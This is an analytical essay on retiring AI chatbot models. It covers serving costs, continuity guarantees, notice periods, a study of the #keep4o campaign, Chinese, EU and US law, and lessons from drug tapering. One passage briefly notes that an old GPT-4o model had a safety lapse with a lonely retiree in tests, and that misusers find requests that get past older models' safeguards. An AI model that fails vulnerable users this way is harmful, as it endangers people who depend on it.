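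Since then Anthropic has retired seven more models from its API: Sonnet 3.7, Haiku 3.5, Haiku 3, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and, on 30 November 2026, Sonnet 4.5. Its deprecations page lists no continued access for any of them, but it also omits the arrangement for Opus 3. The company still hopes to make past models publicly available "at some point". So far, Opus 3 looks like an exception rather than the start of a general policy.

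### Why each extra model costs money

In both announcements Anthropic said that the cost of keeping models available rises "roughly linearly" with the number it serves, but it gave no figures. The cost rises because a model can answer quickly only if its weights are already in the memory of the chips that run it, and those chips cannot answer messages meant for another model until the company loads different weights. Mowshowitz points out that the company must either keep chips waiting, which is expensive, or start them up on request, which is slow and also costs money. Engineers also have to keep each model working as the company's other systems change. When the company adds a safeguard, such as a new way of responding to suicidal users, it has to test it on every model it serves.

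In simplified form,

monthly cost = *N* × *F* + *c* × *M*

where *N* is the number of models, *F* is the cost of keeping one model ready and maintained, *M* is the total number of messages and *c* is the cost of answering one. If the same users spread out over ten models instead of one, *M* does not change, but *N* × *F* becomes ten times as large.

A reader of the LessWrong version of *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* questioned this argument because OpenAI had about a hundred models in its API. That suggests a large company can afford to keep many models available. But the total cost can rise with every model and still be affordable, and many of OpenAI's models are small or specialised, which makes *F* lower. OpenAI has also scheduled dozens of them for shutdown.

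### What it might cost to keep one large model

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's size, so this estimate uses a hypothetical model with 600 billion weights of one byte each, or 600 gigabytes. Five H200 chips, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, could hold the weights, but conversations in progress also need memory, and a standard server has eight chips. GMI Cloud rents out H200s for $2.60 an hour each, so one server costs 8 × $2.60 × 730 hours, or about $15,200 a month. If it broke down, everyone would lose access, so the practical minimum is two servers, at about $30,400 a month.

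The number of servers for larger groups depends on how people use the model. The estimates below rest on these assumptions:

- Each user sends 40 messages a day, and each reply takes ten seconds to generate.
- Use at the busiest time is three times the daily average.
- One server can generate 100 replies at once.
- The company keeps one spare server for every ten in use, rounded up.
- Maintenance, monitoring and safety updates take four people's work, at $100,000 a month in total.

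With 100,000 daily users, the model spends 40 million seconds a day generating replies. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the model generates an average of 463 replies at once, and 1,389 at the busiest time. The company needs 14 servers to handle that peak, plus two spares.

| Daily users | Servers | Chip rental a month | Total with staff | Monthly cost per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | $30,400 | $130,400 | $130 |
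| 100,000 | 16 | $243,000 | $343,000 | $3.43 |
| 1,000,000 | 153 | $2.32 million | $2.42 million | $2.42 |

The middle row matches Fortune's estimate of GPT-4o's daily users in early 2026. On these assumptions, a $20 subscription would easily cover the cost per user, but on less favourable ones it might not. IntuitionLabs found that the largest cloud companies charged roughly $6.88 to $14.24 per chip-hour in September 2026. At the top rate, the cost per user rises to about $14. If long conversations limit a server to 25 replies at once, the cost per user is about $10 at GMI Cloud's price and $53 at the top rate. OpenAI's own costs are probably lower than retail prices, but nobody outside the company can check.

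The table also overstates how much a developer saves by retiring the model, because the developer will still need chips to serve the same people on the successor. It saves only the staff time, the spare and idle servers, and whatever the newer model saves on each reply.

For a small group, maintenance costs more than hardware. If the company used a single server and opened the model only from six in the evening until midnight, chip rental for 1,000 people would fall from $30 each to less than $4. The isolated man could still have his nightly conversation. But the assumed staff cost, the figure outsiders know least about, would still be $100 per person. Mowshowitz favours continued access to major models, with slower or less reliable service if necessary, but admits not knowing the cost even to the nearest order of magnitude. If the developer released the weights, 1,000 users could rent a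 server together for about $15 each a month, provided volunteers maintained it.

Under the same assumptions, keeping all seven models that Anthropic has retired since Opus 3 available to a thousand users each would cost about $11 million a year. That is not a trivial cost, but it does not show that keeping one or two of them would be impractical.

Rental prices can also change quickly. According to Tunguz, the price of a B200, a newer chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks in spring 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the typical price in November 2026 at $5.45 for the newest group of chips and $1.60 for the group that includes the H200. Old models can often run on these older, cheaper chips. Even so, chips are sometimes hard to find at any price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes how difficult it is to rent a large cluster. When chips are this scarce,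 keeping an old model may delay a new one or limit how many people can use it. Anthropic now gives capacity for new releases as its reason for retiring models.

### Old safeguards and divided attention

An old model also keeps its weaknesses, such as GPT-4o's lapse with the lonely retiree in Keeman and Keeman's tests. People who want to misuse it have had longer to find requests that get past its safeguards. Its training data is out of date, so its answers may leave out newer medical advice, such as a warning against combining two medicines.

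The developer can correct some of the old model's safety problems by changing the system instructions, filtering replies or sending risky messages to another model. But each correction makes the old model less like the one users wanted to keep, as GPT-4o's subscribers found when OpenAI began rerouting their emotional messages. A developer can't promise both to keep a model exactly the same and to keep improving its safety, so it has to tell users which changes it will make.

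Keeping an old model also divides the staff's attention. The engineer who knows how to repair it may have to work on a security problem in the new one instead. Old models tend to get lower priority. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* warned that deprecated models were likely to be less reliable than active ones. A user who depends on a neglected model may suffer several outages and then lose access to it anyway.

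These costs are a good reason to keep only a few old models available, and only to small groups. They are a weaker reason to end access within days, because a model that was safe enough to sell last month rarely becomes dangerous just because its successor came out.

### Writing a guarantee that the company can keep

A continuity guarantee is a developer's advance commitment to keep a model, or something equivalent, available for a stated time or on stated conditions. In autumn 2024, Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* gave each new model a "Guaranteed Available Until" date at least a year after launch and promised six months' notice before retirement. Anthropic kept all four dates it listed there, but it gave 76 days' notice when it retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025. It now promises 60 days' notice and calls its retirement dates tentative. People who had chosen Sonnet 3.5 partly because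 of the longer notice had no way to hold the company to it. A guarantee should therefore state that later policy changes will not shorten it for models already on sale.

The term of continued access should start when the model closes to new users, so that someone who took it up late gets as much time as everyone else. Closing it also limits the cost, because the number of users can only fall, and prevents new people from becoming dependent on a model that is about to be retired. Anthropic's 2024 page defined a deprecated model as one that existing customers could keep using but new customers could not.

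The developer should promise to keep the old model available only for as long as it can secure the hardware. At the prices above, buying an eight-chip H200 server costs as much as renting one for 21 to 28 months, not counting electricity and upkeep. A developer that promises two years could therefore buy its servers at the start and avoid exposure to changes in rental prices. It should also decide in advance what it will do if few users remain. Slower replies or shorter hours of availability would hurt users less than losing the model.

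A guarantee along these lines might read:

> We will keep the March 2027 version of this model in our app and API for two years after we close it to new users. Anyone who used it before then may continue, at no more than our standard subscription price. People on the free plan will keep a daily allowance of messages. Your saved notes will still work with it. If fewer than 1,000 people use the model in a week, we may slow it down or open it for only six hours a day. We may add safeguards, and will tell you when they change how the model replies. We may end access early only if continued use is causing serious harm or the law requires it. If we do, we will publish our reasons, ask an independent reviewer to check them, and help you find an alternative. No later change to our terms will shorten these two years.

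Naming a version prevents the problem with `chatgpt-4o-latest`, because the developer has to save that version before making the promise. The safety exception answers Haggstrom's objection, but it requires evidence of harm, so the company could not invoke it just because the model had become expensive or outdated. The guarantee would still be worth little if the company ran out of money, unless somebody else had the weights and the money to run them.

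Two years would be more than enough for the novelist and probably for the isolated man, though it would disappoint anyone who wants GPT-4o for life. A smaller developer might be able to afford only six months. It should promise six months and extend the term if it can, because users can plan more easily around a short guarantee than around an open-ended offer that the company may withdraw with two weeks' notice.

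## Giving notice and meeting the law

Few models come with such a guarantee. Most users learn how long they have left only when the company announces the retirement, and notice has ranged from none to more than six months.

### How much notice companies give

| Model and product | Announced | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, API | 30 June 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 189 days |
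| GPT-4o, ChatGPT | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | none |
| GPT-5, ChatGPT (paid plans) | 12 November 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 93 days |
| GPT-5.1, ChatGPT (paid plans) | 11 December 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-4o, ChatGPT (paid plans) | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Haiku 3, API | 19 February 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 60 days |
| Chinese companion services | 10 April 2026 (new rules published) | 15 July 2026 (rules in force) | 96 days, for companies |
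| GPT-4.5, ChatGPT (paid plans) | 28 May 2026 | 27 June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, ChatGPT (paid plans) | 28 May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ChatGPT | 23 November 2026 | 23 December 2026 (planned) | 30 days |

OpenAI has often kept ChatGPT's previous main model available to paying users for about three months after replacing it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) set that period for GPT-5 so that people could compare the two models at their own pace. A month later, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* set the same period for GPT-5.1, and Quartz (2026) reported it for GPT-5.3. Free users had no such period.

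Users of some other models have had less notice. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI gave o3's users 90 days and GPT-4.5's users 30, and described both models as having limited usage. The notice for GPT-5.6 Sol may have been shorter than the table suggests. It is dated 23 November, but Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a page that tracks such announcements, first recorded it on 3 December. If OpenAI published it only then, users had 20 days.

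Anthropic gave API customers about six months' notice for the models it began retiring in the first half of 2025. These included Claude Sonnet 3, the model mourned at the San Francisco funeral, so its API customers had about six months, not the two months that Platformer reported. By February 2026, Anthropic was giving Claude Haiku 3's users exactly the 60 days' notice it now promises.

The Chinese row shows the time companies had to prepare, not the notice users received. In the month the rules took effect, the companies behind two Chinese chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, moved some users or cut them off. Any company that closed a service because of the rules had known the date for 96 days and could have given its users most of that time as notice.

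### OpenAI's promise about GPT-4o

In the August 2025 post that Willison quotes, Altman promised "plenty of notice" but did not say how much. Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was more specific. In an interview with The Verge that techyes reposted, he promised to tell people when and how GPT-4o would be retired, "just like we do in the API and on our enterprise plans". In November, OpenAI added that retiring GPT-5 would not affect other older models, and that it would announce future retirements clearly and give users time to prepare.

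Turley's comparison allows a rough estimate of "plenty". OpenAI's records show at least three months' notice for every API model whose retirement it announced between April and early August 2025. GPT-4o's subscribers got fifteen days, about a sixth of that. Users of GPT-5, which left ChatGPT on the same day, had known for three months. OpenAI's current API policy gives two weeks as an example of the "much shorter notice" it allows for preview models. OpenAI advises businesses not to use these models for critical work unless they can switch quickly.

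In OpenAI's defence, Altman never specified how much notice it would give, and subscribers did learn the retirement date in advance this time. But they did not get plenty of notice by any standard OpenAI then applied to its other customers.

The announcement also omitted two facts that anyone planning a move needed. OpenAI wrote that there were no changes in the API "at this time", although `chatgpt-4o-latest` was due to shut down there nineteen days later. It cited improvements in GPT-5.1 without mentioning that this model had only six weeks left in ChatGPT.

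### What users need the time for

Notice lets people plan, copy their data, say goodbye and object, and these take very different amounts of time. Downloading a year of conversations may take an evening. Saying goodbye takes longer for some people than for others, but nobody can do it if they learn of the retirement after the model is gone. The novelist with a third of her book left to write needs months to finish it, or at least a few weeks to find out whether another model can write in her narrator's voice.

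Some users will also miss a short notice. Someone who opens the app once a month has about an even chance of not opening it during a fifteen-day notice period. If billing dates are spread evenly over the month, about half of ChatGPT's monthly subscribers had already paid by 29 January for days after GPT-4o's removal. They could still use the rest of ChatGPT, but some were paying mainly for that model.

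Objecting is worthwhile only if the company might change its mind. In August 2025, users objected after OpenAI removed GPT-4o, and the company reversed the decision within days. In 2026 they could object beforehand, and posts in the campaign to keep the model peaked around its retirement, but OpenAI went ahead on schedule. A notice period gives users time to object but doesn't oblige anyone to consider their objections. For objections to be considered, the company has to say who will read them and respond while it can still postpone the retirement.

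Notice itself can distress users, because they have to live with a known end date. Three days before GPT-4o left ChatGPT, Quiroz-Gutierrez described some users as panicking. For the isolated man, every conversation in those two weeks was one of the last. A three-month countdown might have spread his distress out, or it might have prolonged it. Nobody seems to have compared long and short notice for chatbots, and Wu notes that evidence on how well particular retirement arrangements work is still limited.

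This is a weak argument that a sudden end is kinder, because people who would rather not count the days can ignore the reminders, but people who needed the time can't get it back. It does count against very long notice periods and constant reminders. People also keep using the model during the notice period, which is a reason for shorter notice if the model is harming them.

### What the #keep4o campaigners asked for

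Wu's study, published in August 2026, is the largest of the campaign. It covers 61,846 public posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written in 38 languages between 1 August 2025 and 31 March 2026. Wu left out replies, reposts and quote posts, then had GPT-4o mini sort the rest according to written definitions. The model first set aside posts too thin to interpret, such as strings of hashtags, which left 57,419. It then recorded each post's main theme, up to two reasons for keeping GPT-4o, and what the writer wanted done.

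About 40% of the usable posts gave a reason. Among those:

- 37% cited trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship
- 31% cited the model's style or the quality of its replies
- 29% cited users' rights, such as being informed or having a choice
- 28% said there was no equivalent alternative
- 25% appealed to wider values, such as accessibility
- 11% cited personal support or a shared working history

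Of these reasons, appeals to users' rights were the most likely to appear alone. About a third of the posts that appealed to rights gave no other reason, compared with about a tenth of those that praised GPT-4o's style. Some people evidently thought the process was wrong regardless of how they felt about the model.

Nearly half of the usable posts made a specific demand, most often for accountability or access. Of the posts with a demand, about 20% asked for more control over which model people use and when they have to move, and 21% asked OpenAI to stop altering the model's behaviour through changes such as rerouting and safety filters. Only 12% asked for a fair transition, a category that combines reasonable notice with time to migrate, compatibility and an adequate replacement. Wu's figures don't separate requests for longer notice from the rest of this category, so at most about 12% asked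 for it.

The others may also have found fifteen days too short. Most were campaigning for GPT-4o to stay, and people who oppose a retirement seldom ask for a later date. Only 2% of the usable posts were mainly about alternatives or ways to move. Still, the numbers suggest that longer notice alone would have left much of the anger in place. Wu concludes that companies make these decisions while users bear the effects, and that users need a regular way to report those effects before a decision is final.

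Like Lai's smaller sample, this one consists of campaigners, because it was drawn from a single hashtag, which is a demand to keep the model. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, so a few frequent posters could have shifted the percentages.

The machine sorting adds uncertainty. Wu has so far tested it only for reasons, by comparing five language models' labels on 200 posts with those of one human researcher. Wu measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the six main reasons, kappa between the human and the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. That is high enough to show that several reasons were common, but not to rank reasons only a few points apart.

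### What Chinese law requires

China has a rule specifically for ending a companion service. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction.

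Article 20 of *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), as translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa, requires a provider that stops its service to tell users beforehand. If it can't, it must promptly publish an announcement. Article 16 requires providers to let users copy and delete their interaction data, including their chat history.

Article 20 sets no minimum notice period, so a day's warning might satisfy it. It also doesn't specify when a company may claim that advance notice was impossible. A sudden safety problem is one plausible case, since Article 24 requires providers that discover a major safety risk to act, for example by restricting functions or suspending the service. Article 16 doesn't specify how long the copying option must last after a closure. If a company closes without warning and switches off its servers, users may have a right to copy their chats but be unable to use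 it.

The Article also applies to stopping a service, not to replacing the model inside it. If a companion app changed its model but stayed open, its users would probably have no right to notice, even if they no longer recognised their companion. The regulator might hear about the change before they did, because Article 22 requires a provider to carry out a safety assessment and report it to the provincial authorities when new technology significantly changes the service.

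The Measures also leave out many practical users. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), work assistants, question-answering and educational services are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. The novelist's writing assistant would probably be exempt. The isolated man's case is harder because he uses a general assistant as a companion, and the Measures don't specify whether the exemption depends on the product's design or on how he uses it. Latham & Watkins also think the Measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

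Enforcement is especially weak when a service shuts down. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can issue a warning and order the provider to correct the problem. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). An order to stop has no effect on a company that has already closed. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers people's life or health and harm results.

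### What European and American law requires

The European Union's 2019 directive on digital content and services regulates changes to digital services in general. It applies when consumers pay for a service, and often when they supply personal data instead of money. Under Article 19, a company may change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract only for a valid reason that the contract provides for. It must also inform consumers clearly and may not charge them for the change.

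If the change makes the service worse for a consumer in more than a minor way, the company must tell them reasonably in advance, in a form they can keep. The consumer may cancel without charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. The consumer loses this right if the company lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra cost, which gives companies a reason to offer legacy access.

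Whether replacing a model makes a service worse under the directive is debatable. The test is objective and considers such things as the service's purpose, quality and functions. A subscriber whose working method no longer functions could reasonably argue that the service is worse. Someone who misses the old model's familiar voice would have a harder case, especially if the new model does better on tests. A consumer who wins gains the right to leave the contract, but not to get the old model back.

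When a whole service closes, national contract law matters more. Under a 1993 EU directive, a contract term may be unfair if it lets a business end an open-ended contract without reasonable notice, unless there are serious grounds for doing so. The directive doesn't set a fixed length for reasonable notice either. EU data protection law also lets people obtain the personal data they provided in a form they can take elsewhere. This right covers a user's own messages more clearly than the model's replies, so users may be able to obtain only their own side of a conversation.

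In the United States, California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots. New York's took effect in November 2025 and California's SB 243 in January 2026. Both cover what happens during conversations, with rules on telling users that they are talking to an AI and a requirement that operators have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. As enacted, neither requires operators to give notice before a companion closes or changes, or to let users copy their chats. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but closing a companion suddenly doesn't violate it.

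General consumer protection law fills a little of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so a company that promised six months' notice and gave two weeks would be taking a legal risk. A promise of "plenty" of notice is much harder to enforce. Companies that want users to trust their promises should therefore specify the length of notice in numbers.

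### What an adequate notice contains

Three months is a sensible minimum for a model in a consumer app. OpenAI has managed it for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and o3. It includes at least two billing dates for every monthly subscriber, reaches most people who use the app only occasionally, and leaves time to answer objections. API customers who have to test and rebuild software may need the six months that OpenAI normally promises them. The notice itself should cover the following:

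- **The model and products affected.** Name the exact version and every plan, and include any end dates already set elsewhere, such as in the API.
- **A fixed last day.** The company may postpone it, but should bring it forward only for safety or legal reasons.
- **The reasons.** If low usage is one of them, say what the percentage is a share of, and whether free users could choose the model.
- **What happens to existing chats.** OpenAI did this reasonably well for GPT-4o, by naming the models that would take over old conversations and custom GPTs.
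- **How to get a copy.** It should include the model's replies and saved notes, and stay available for a stated time after the last day.
- **The successor and its own expected lifetime.** Nobody should have to move twice in six weeks without knowing it.
- **How to object.** Say who reviews objections, and promise a published answer at least a month before the last day.
- **What users can do about money.** This means a refund for the unused part of a subscription, on request.

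Some people will object even when they are given notice. *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's forum by a user who had built routines around GPT-5.1, asked for the model back after its three months had run out, or else for paid legacy access or a stable version in the API. Notice can't settle this complaint, because it is about the retirement itself. The company can still reply and say whether it will keep the weights.

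The notice has to reach the people affected, and a blog post reaches mainly those who follow the company. A developer can see which accounts have used the model in recent months, so it can email them and show a message in the app. One reminder a month before the retirement date and another in the last week are probably enough. A countdown above every conversation would make the wait worse for people already finding it hard.

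If a safety problem or a court order makes three months' notice impossible, the company should give as much notice as it can and explain why it is short. It should still let users copy their conversations for the rest of the three months, since they can do this after the model has gone.

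## Setting the pace of withdrawal

A company that gives three months' notice must choose whether to keep the old model fully available until the last day or reduce access in steps. Doctors face a similar choice when a patient stops taking a drug, and they usually lower the dose gradually, which they call tapering. The case for doing the same with a chatbot, which many people would expect to be kinder to users, depends on why tapering helps patients. The evidence that it does help them is patchier than its popularity suggests.

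### Why doctors taper drugs

The body adjusts to a drug taken for months. If a sedative dampens nerve activity every day, the nervous system becomes more excitable to compensate. This compensation outlasts the drug for a while, so a patient who stops may sleep worse and feel more anxious than before treatment. Horowitz, Lamberson and colleagues (2026), in *Pharmacological principles for safe benzodiazepine and Z-drug dose reduction*, call this physical dependence and distinguish it from addiction, which also involves craving and compulsive use. People who take a drug exactly as prescribed can become physically dependent on it. Tapering, or reducing the dose gradually, gives the body time to readjust.

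The size of each reduction matters because the relationship between a drug's dose and its effect is curved. Many antidepressants block the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the chemical messenger serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells. *The relationship between dose and serotonin transporter occupancy of antidepressants* (Sørensen, Ruhé and Munkholm, 2021) reviewed 17 brain-imaging studies of how many transporters each dose blocks. For citalopram, 1 mg blocked about 16% of them, 2.5 mg blocked 42% and 5 mg blocked 67%. A dose of 60 mg blocked 87%, so the last 55 mg added only 20 percentage points. Each figure is an average from just two people, but other antidepressants followed a similar curve.

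The curve has the form

share blocked = maximum × dose ÷ (*K* + dose)

where *K* is the dose that produces half the maximum effect. One of the studies put *K* for citalopram at 3.4 mg. The table uses that value and assumes a maximum of 90%. It compares two ways of stopping a daily dose of 20 mg in four steps.

| Step | Equal cuts in dose | Fall in share blocked | Hyperbolic cuts | Fall in share blocked |
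|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 15 mg | 4 points | 20 to 6.1 mg | 19 points |
| 2 | 15 to 10 mg | 6 points | 6.1 to 2.5 mg | 19 points |
| 3 | 10 to 5 mg | 14 points | 2.5 to 0.9 mg | 19 points |
| 4 | 5 mg to none | 54 points | 0.9 mg to none | 19 points |

With four equal cuts, the last has about fifteen times the effect of the first. A patient who managed three cuts easily may find the fourth overwhelming. Hyperbolic tapering makes the cuts smaller as the dose falls so that each has the same effect. In practice, doctors use more than four steps, and the final doses are often so small that patients need a liquid version of the drug.

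This theory is plausible, but nobody has tested it properly. Sørensen and colleagues describe a rapid fall in blocked transporters as one proposed cause of withdrawal symptoms. Ostuzzi, Gastaldon and colleagues (2026) report in *Safe discontinuation of antidepressants in individuals with clinically remitted depressive disorders* that no randomised trial has compared equal dose cuts with hyperbolic ones. They are running one in Italy with a planned 150 patients and expect to finish follow-up in July 2027. Their equal-cut schedule lasts 4 to 10 weeks and their hyperbolic schedule lasts 12 to 20, so if the hyperbolic group does better, the reason could be the extra time rather than the shape of the taper.

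### Stopping antidepressants

Many patients relapse even after a taper. Lewis, Marston and colleagues recruited 478 patients from 150 general practices in England for the ANTLER trial, reported in *Trial of Discontinuation vs Maintenance of Antidepressants in Primary Care*. All had taken an antidepressant for at least nine months and felt well enough to consider stopping. In this blinded trial, half kept their usual dose. Most of the others took half their dose daily for a month, then every other day for another month, then a placebo.

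Within a year, 56% of those who stopped taking antidepressants had relapsed into depression, compared with 39% of those who continued. After 12 weeks, those who had stopped reported an average of 3.1 new or worse symptoms from a list of 15, compared with 1.3 for those who continued. The trial compared stopping with continuing, so it cannot show whether a faster or slower taper would have gone better. It also excluded paroxetine and venlafaxine, which are harder to stop.

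Researchers disagree about how common antidepressant withdrawal symptoms are. *Incidence of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms* (2024) pooled 79 studies and found that 31% of people had at least one symptom after stopping an antidepressant, as did 17% of people who stopped a placebo. Symptoms were severe in 2.8% of the antidepressant group and 0.6% of the placebo group. In *Incidence and nature of antidepressant discontinuation symptoms*, Kalfas, Tsapekos and colleagues (2025) found that a week after stopping, people had on average about one more symptom than those who stayed on an antidepressant or stopped a placebo. Dizziness was the most common symptom, and stopping was not linked to lower mood. Ostuzzi and colleagues cite an earlier review in which about half of patients had symptoms, and half of those cases were severe.

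The placebo figure is the most relevant one for chatbots. Some people in the placebo group presumably had ordinary headaches and bad nights, but others may have felt ill because they expected to, and that can happen whether or not a drug is involved.

To compare fast and slow tapers, Ostuzzi and colleagues cite a network meta-analysis of 17,379 participants. This method combines trials of different pairs of treatments, so researchers can estimate how two treatments compare even if few trials tested them side by side. Tapering over more than four weeks with psychological support roughly halved the risk of relapse compared with stopping abruptly. If 40 in every 100 patients relapsed after stopping abruptly, about 21 would relapse after a slow taper with support. Without support, about 32 would relapse after a slow taper, but the data are compatible with anything from 22 to 47. The analysis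 therefore does not establish that tapering slowly helps by itself.

Even the result for supported tapering is less certain than it appears. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review and network meta-analysis of antidepressant deprescribing strategies*, the psychiatrist Sameer Jauhar noted that it rests on less than 5% of the participants. Between a quarter and more than half of people in those groups were still taking antidepressants, or had gone back to them, during the follow-up. Ian Maidment, a professor of clinical pharmacy, added that the four-week cutoff between fast and slow tapering was arbitrary, since many people take far longer.

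Patients also differ in the pace they want. *Outcomes of hyperbolic tapering of antidepressants* reports limited withdrawal among 608 Dutch patients who reduced their dose by a tiny amount every day, most of whom had failed to stop before. The study had no comparison group and included only those who sent in daily ratings, out of 3,956 who had received the tapering kit. But in *Toolkit to prompt and support stopping antidepressants in general practice*, Moura Ferreira, McDonald and colleagues (2026) interviewed Australian patients with hyperbolic tapering plans and found that many thought the plans too long. Some tapered faster and others stopped at once.

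### Sedatives and opioids

Benzodiazepines, sedatives such as diazepam (Valium), give the clearest reason to avoid a sudden end. Stopping them abruptly can cause seizures that may be fatal, and Horowitz and colleagues report that every guideline advises against it. A 2025 guideline from the American Society of Addiction Medicine and nine other medical societies recommends reducing the daily dose by 5% to 10% every two to four weeks. If the cuts are equal, reaching zero takes 20 to 80 weeks. For patients who develop withdrawal symptoms, the guideline suggests hyperbolic cuts, which get smaller as the dose falls. Horowitz, who co-wrote the handbook that the guideline cites for this method, wants guidelines to recommend it more generally while researchers run the trials that haven't yet been done.

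Faster tapers often fail. In one trial that Horowitz and colleagues describe, doctors cut the original dose by a quarter each week. Nine in ten patients had withdrawal symptoms, and these symptoms prevented 32% to 42% of patients from stopping, depending on the type of drug. *Comparative effectiveness of interventions to facilitate deprescription of benzodiazepines* pooled five trials with 839 patients and found, with low certainty, that tapering made little or no difference to how many people stopped. Those trials compared tapering with usual care, not with stopping abruptly.

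Stopping may also carry risks that a taper doesn't remove. *Benzodiazepine Discontinuation and Mortality Among Patients Receiving Long-Term Benzodiazepine Therapy* (Maust, Petzold and colleagues, 2023) draws on the insurance records of 353,576 Americans. Those who stopped were about 1.6 times as likely to die within a year as those who continued. Stopping may not have caused the extra deaths, because people often stop a medicine when they become seriously ill, and the researchers could adjust only for illnesses in the records.

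The evidence on opioids raises a similar concern about tapers themselves. *Association of Dose Tapering With Overdose or Mental Health Crisis Among Patients Prescribed Long-term Opioids* (Agnoli, Xing and colleagues, 2021) followed 113,618 Americans who had taken a stable, fairly high dose for a year. After a reduction of at least 15%, patients had 9.3 overdoses or withdrawal episodes per 100 patients per year, compared with 5.5 among patients whose dose stayed the same. For mental health crises, such as suicide attempts, the rates were 7.6 and 3.3. The risks were higher when doses were reduced faster.

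Many American doctors were cutting opioid doses in those years under pressure from guidelines, insurers and regulators, so some of these patients probably had no choice. The records don't show which ones, and patients already in trouble may have been more likely to have their doses cut. Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that a schedule is safe just because it is gradual, since patients whose doses are reduced slowly, against their will and with no other treatment for their pain, still lose relief.

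### Smoking

Smokers have sometimes done better by stopping suddenly than by cutting down gradually. In *Gradual Versus Abrupt Smoking Cessation*, Lindson-Hawley, Banting and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 697 smokers in England to one of two methods. Everyone chose a quit day two weeks ahead. One group smoked as usual until then, while the other cut down by 75% over the two weeks. Both groups had nicotine replacement and support from a nurse.

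Four weeks after the quit day, 49% of the abrupt group were not smoking, compared with 39% of the gradual group. After six months, the figures were 22% and 15.5%. Fewer people in the gradual group tried to quit, which suggests that cutting down was hard. People who said beforehand that they preferred to quit gradually were also less likely to succeed than those who preferred to quit abruptly. So it is risky to assume people will pick the pace that works best for them.

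*Smoking reduction interventions for smoking cessation* (Lindson, Klemperer and colleagues, 2019) combined 22 trials with 9,219 people and found no difference in long-term success between gradual and abrupt quitting.

The abrupt group in the English trial knew their quit date, smoked as normal until then and had help. Their position was somewhat like that of users whose model stays fully available until its last day. It was very different from that of GPT-4o's users in August 2025, who had no warning. But smokers in a trial want to stop, and success means not smoking. Most users of a retired model never wanted to stop using it, and a developer has no reason to count a happy move to another model as a failure.

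### What counts as a dose of a chatbot

Habit, anticipation and the loss of a way of coping could each make losing access to a chatbot hard. A user who opens the app whenever he gets into bed will keep reaching for it. One who knows the retirement date may feel worse before access changes, and one who used the model to calm down after nightmares will need another way to do so from the first night it is gone. Pharmacology can't predict how users will react to a given reduction in access, because a chatbot does not occupy a receptor.

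To taper access, a developer has to choose what to reduce. Minutes are easy to count, but some may matter more to the user than others. If the isolated man gets most of his comfort from the first ten minutes of his nightly hour, he loses little when the limit drops from sixty minutes to fifty and a lot when it drops from ten to none. The novelist needs sessions long enough for the model to read a chapter and help her revise it, so a limit of ten minutes a day might be almost as bad for her as no access. A daily limit can also end a conversation when the user most needs it to continue.

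Reducing the number of days the model is available avoids that problem. The user still has the whole model for as long as he needs it on the remaining days, and he can find out how he manages with something else when it is unavailable. He also knows in advance which evenings he will be without it.

Removing features one by one is the worst choice. If a company first takes away the voice, then the memory and then the affectionate tone, users are left with a different companion rather than a reduced version of the one they knew. When Luka removed erotic roleplay from Replika, many users reacted as though they had lost the companion, although it was still there. Do and colleagues looked at the five cases in which companies restricted what people could discuss or ask for, and judged that every restriction weakened something that sustained the relationship, even though the service kept running.

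### What carries over from medicine

Four parts of good tapering don't depend on chemistry: the person agrees to it, goes at their own pace, has support, and can pause if they get worse. The opioid and smoking studies suggest that agreement matters because cutting down takes effort, and people who didn't choose it have little reason to persist. The antidepressant trials give some support for combining a taper with psychological help. Pausing is ordinary practice. In Ostuzzi and colleagues' trial, doctors may wait if a patient's symptoms are mild, and may slow the taper or restore the previous dose if they are disabling.

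Doctors also have a procedure for switching a patient from one drug to another, which is closer to what usually happens when a developer retires a model. In a cross-taper, they lower the dose of the old drug while raising the dose of the new one. In their trial, Ostuzzi and colleagues use a cross-taper for patients who have to change antidepressants. A developer could do the same by letting people use the old model and its successor side by side, with the same saved notes, and moving conversations across a few at a time.

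The drug schedules themselves don't carry over. There is no reason to think that 10% a fortnight is the right rate for a chatbot, or that the last steps must be the smallest. Losing a chatbot also has no equivalent of the seizures that make it dangerous to stop a benzodiazepine overnight. A distressed user may be in serious danger because of their circumstances and state of mind, but a slower schedule will not necessarily reduce that danger. Most of the volunteers in Zhao and colleagues' trial coped with giving up every AI assistant at once, although they had agreed to it.

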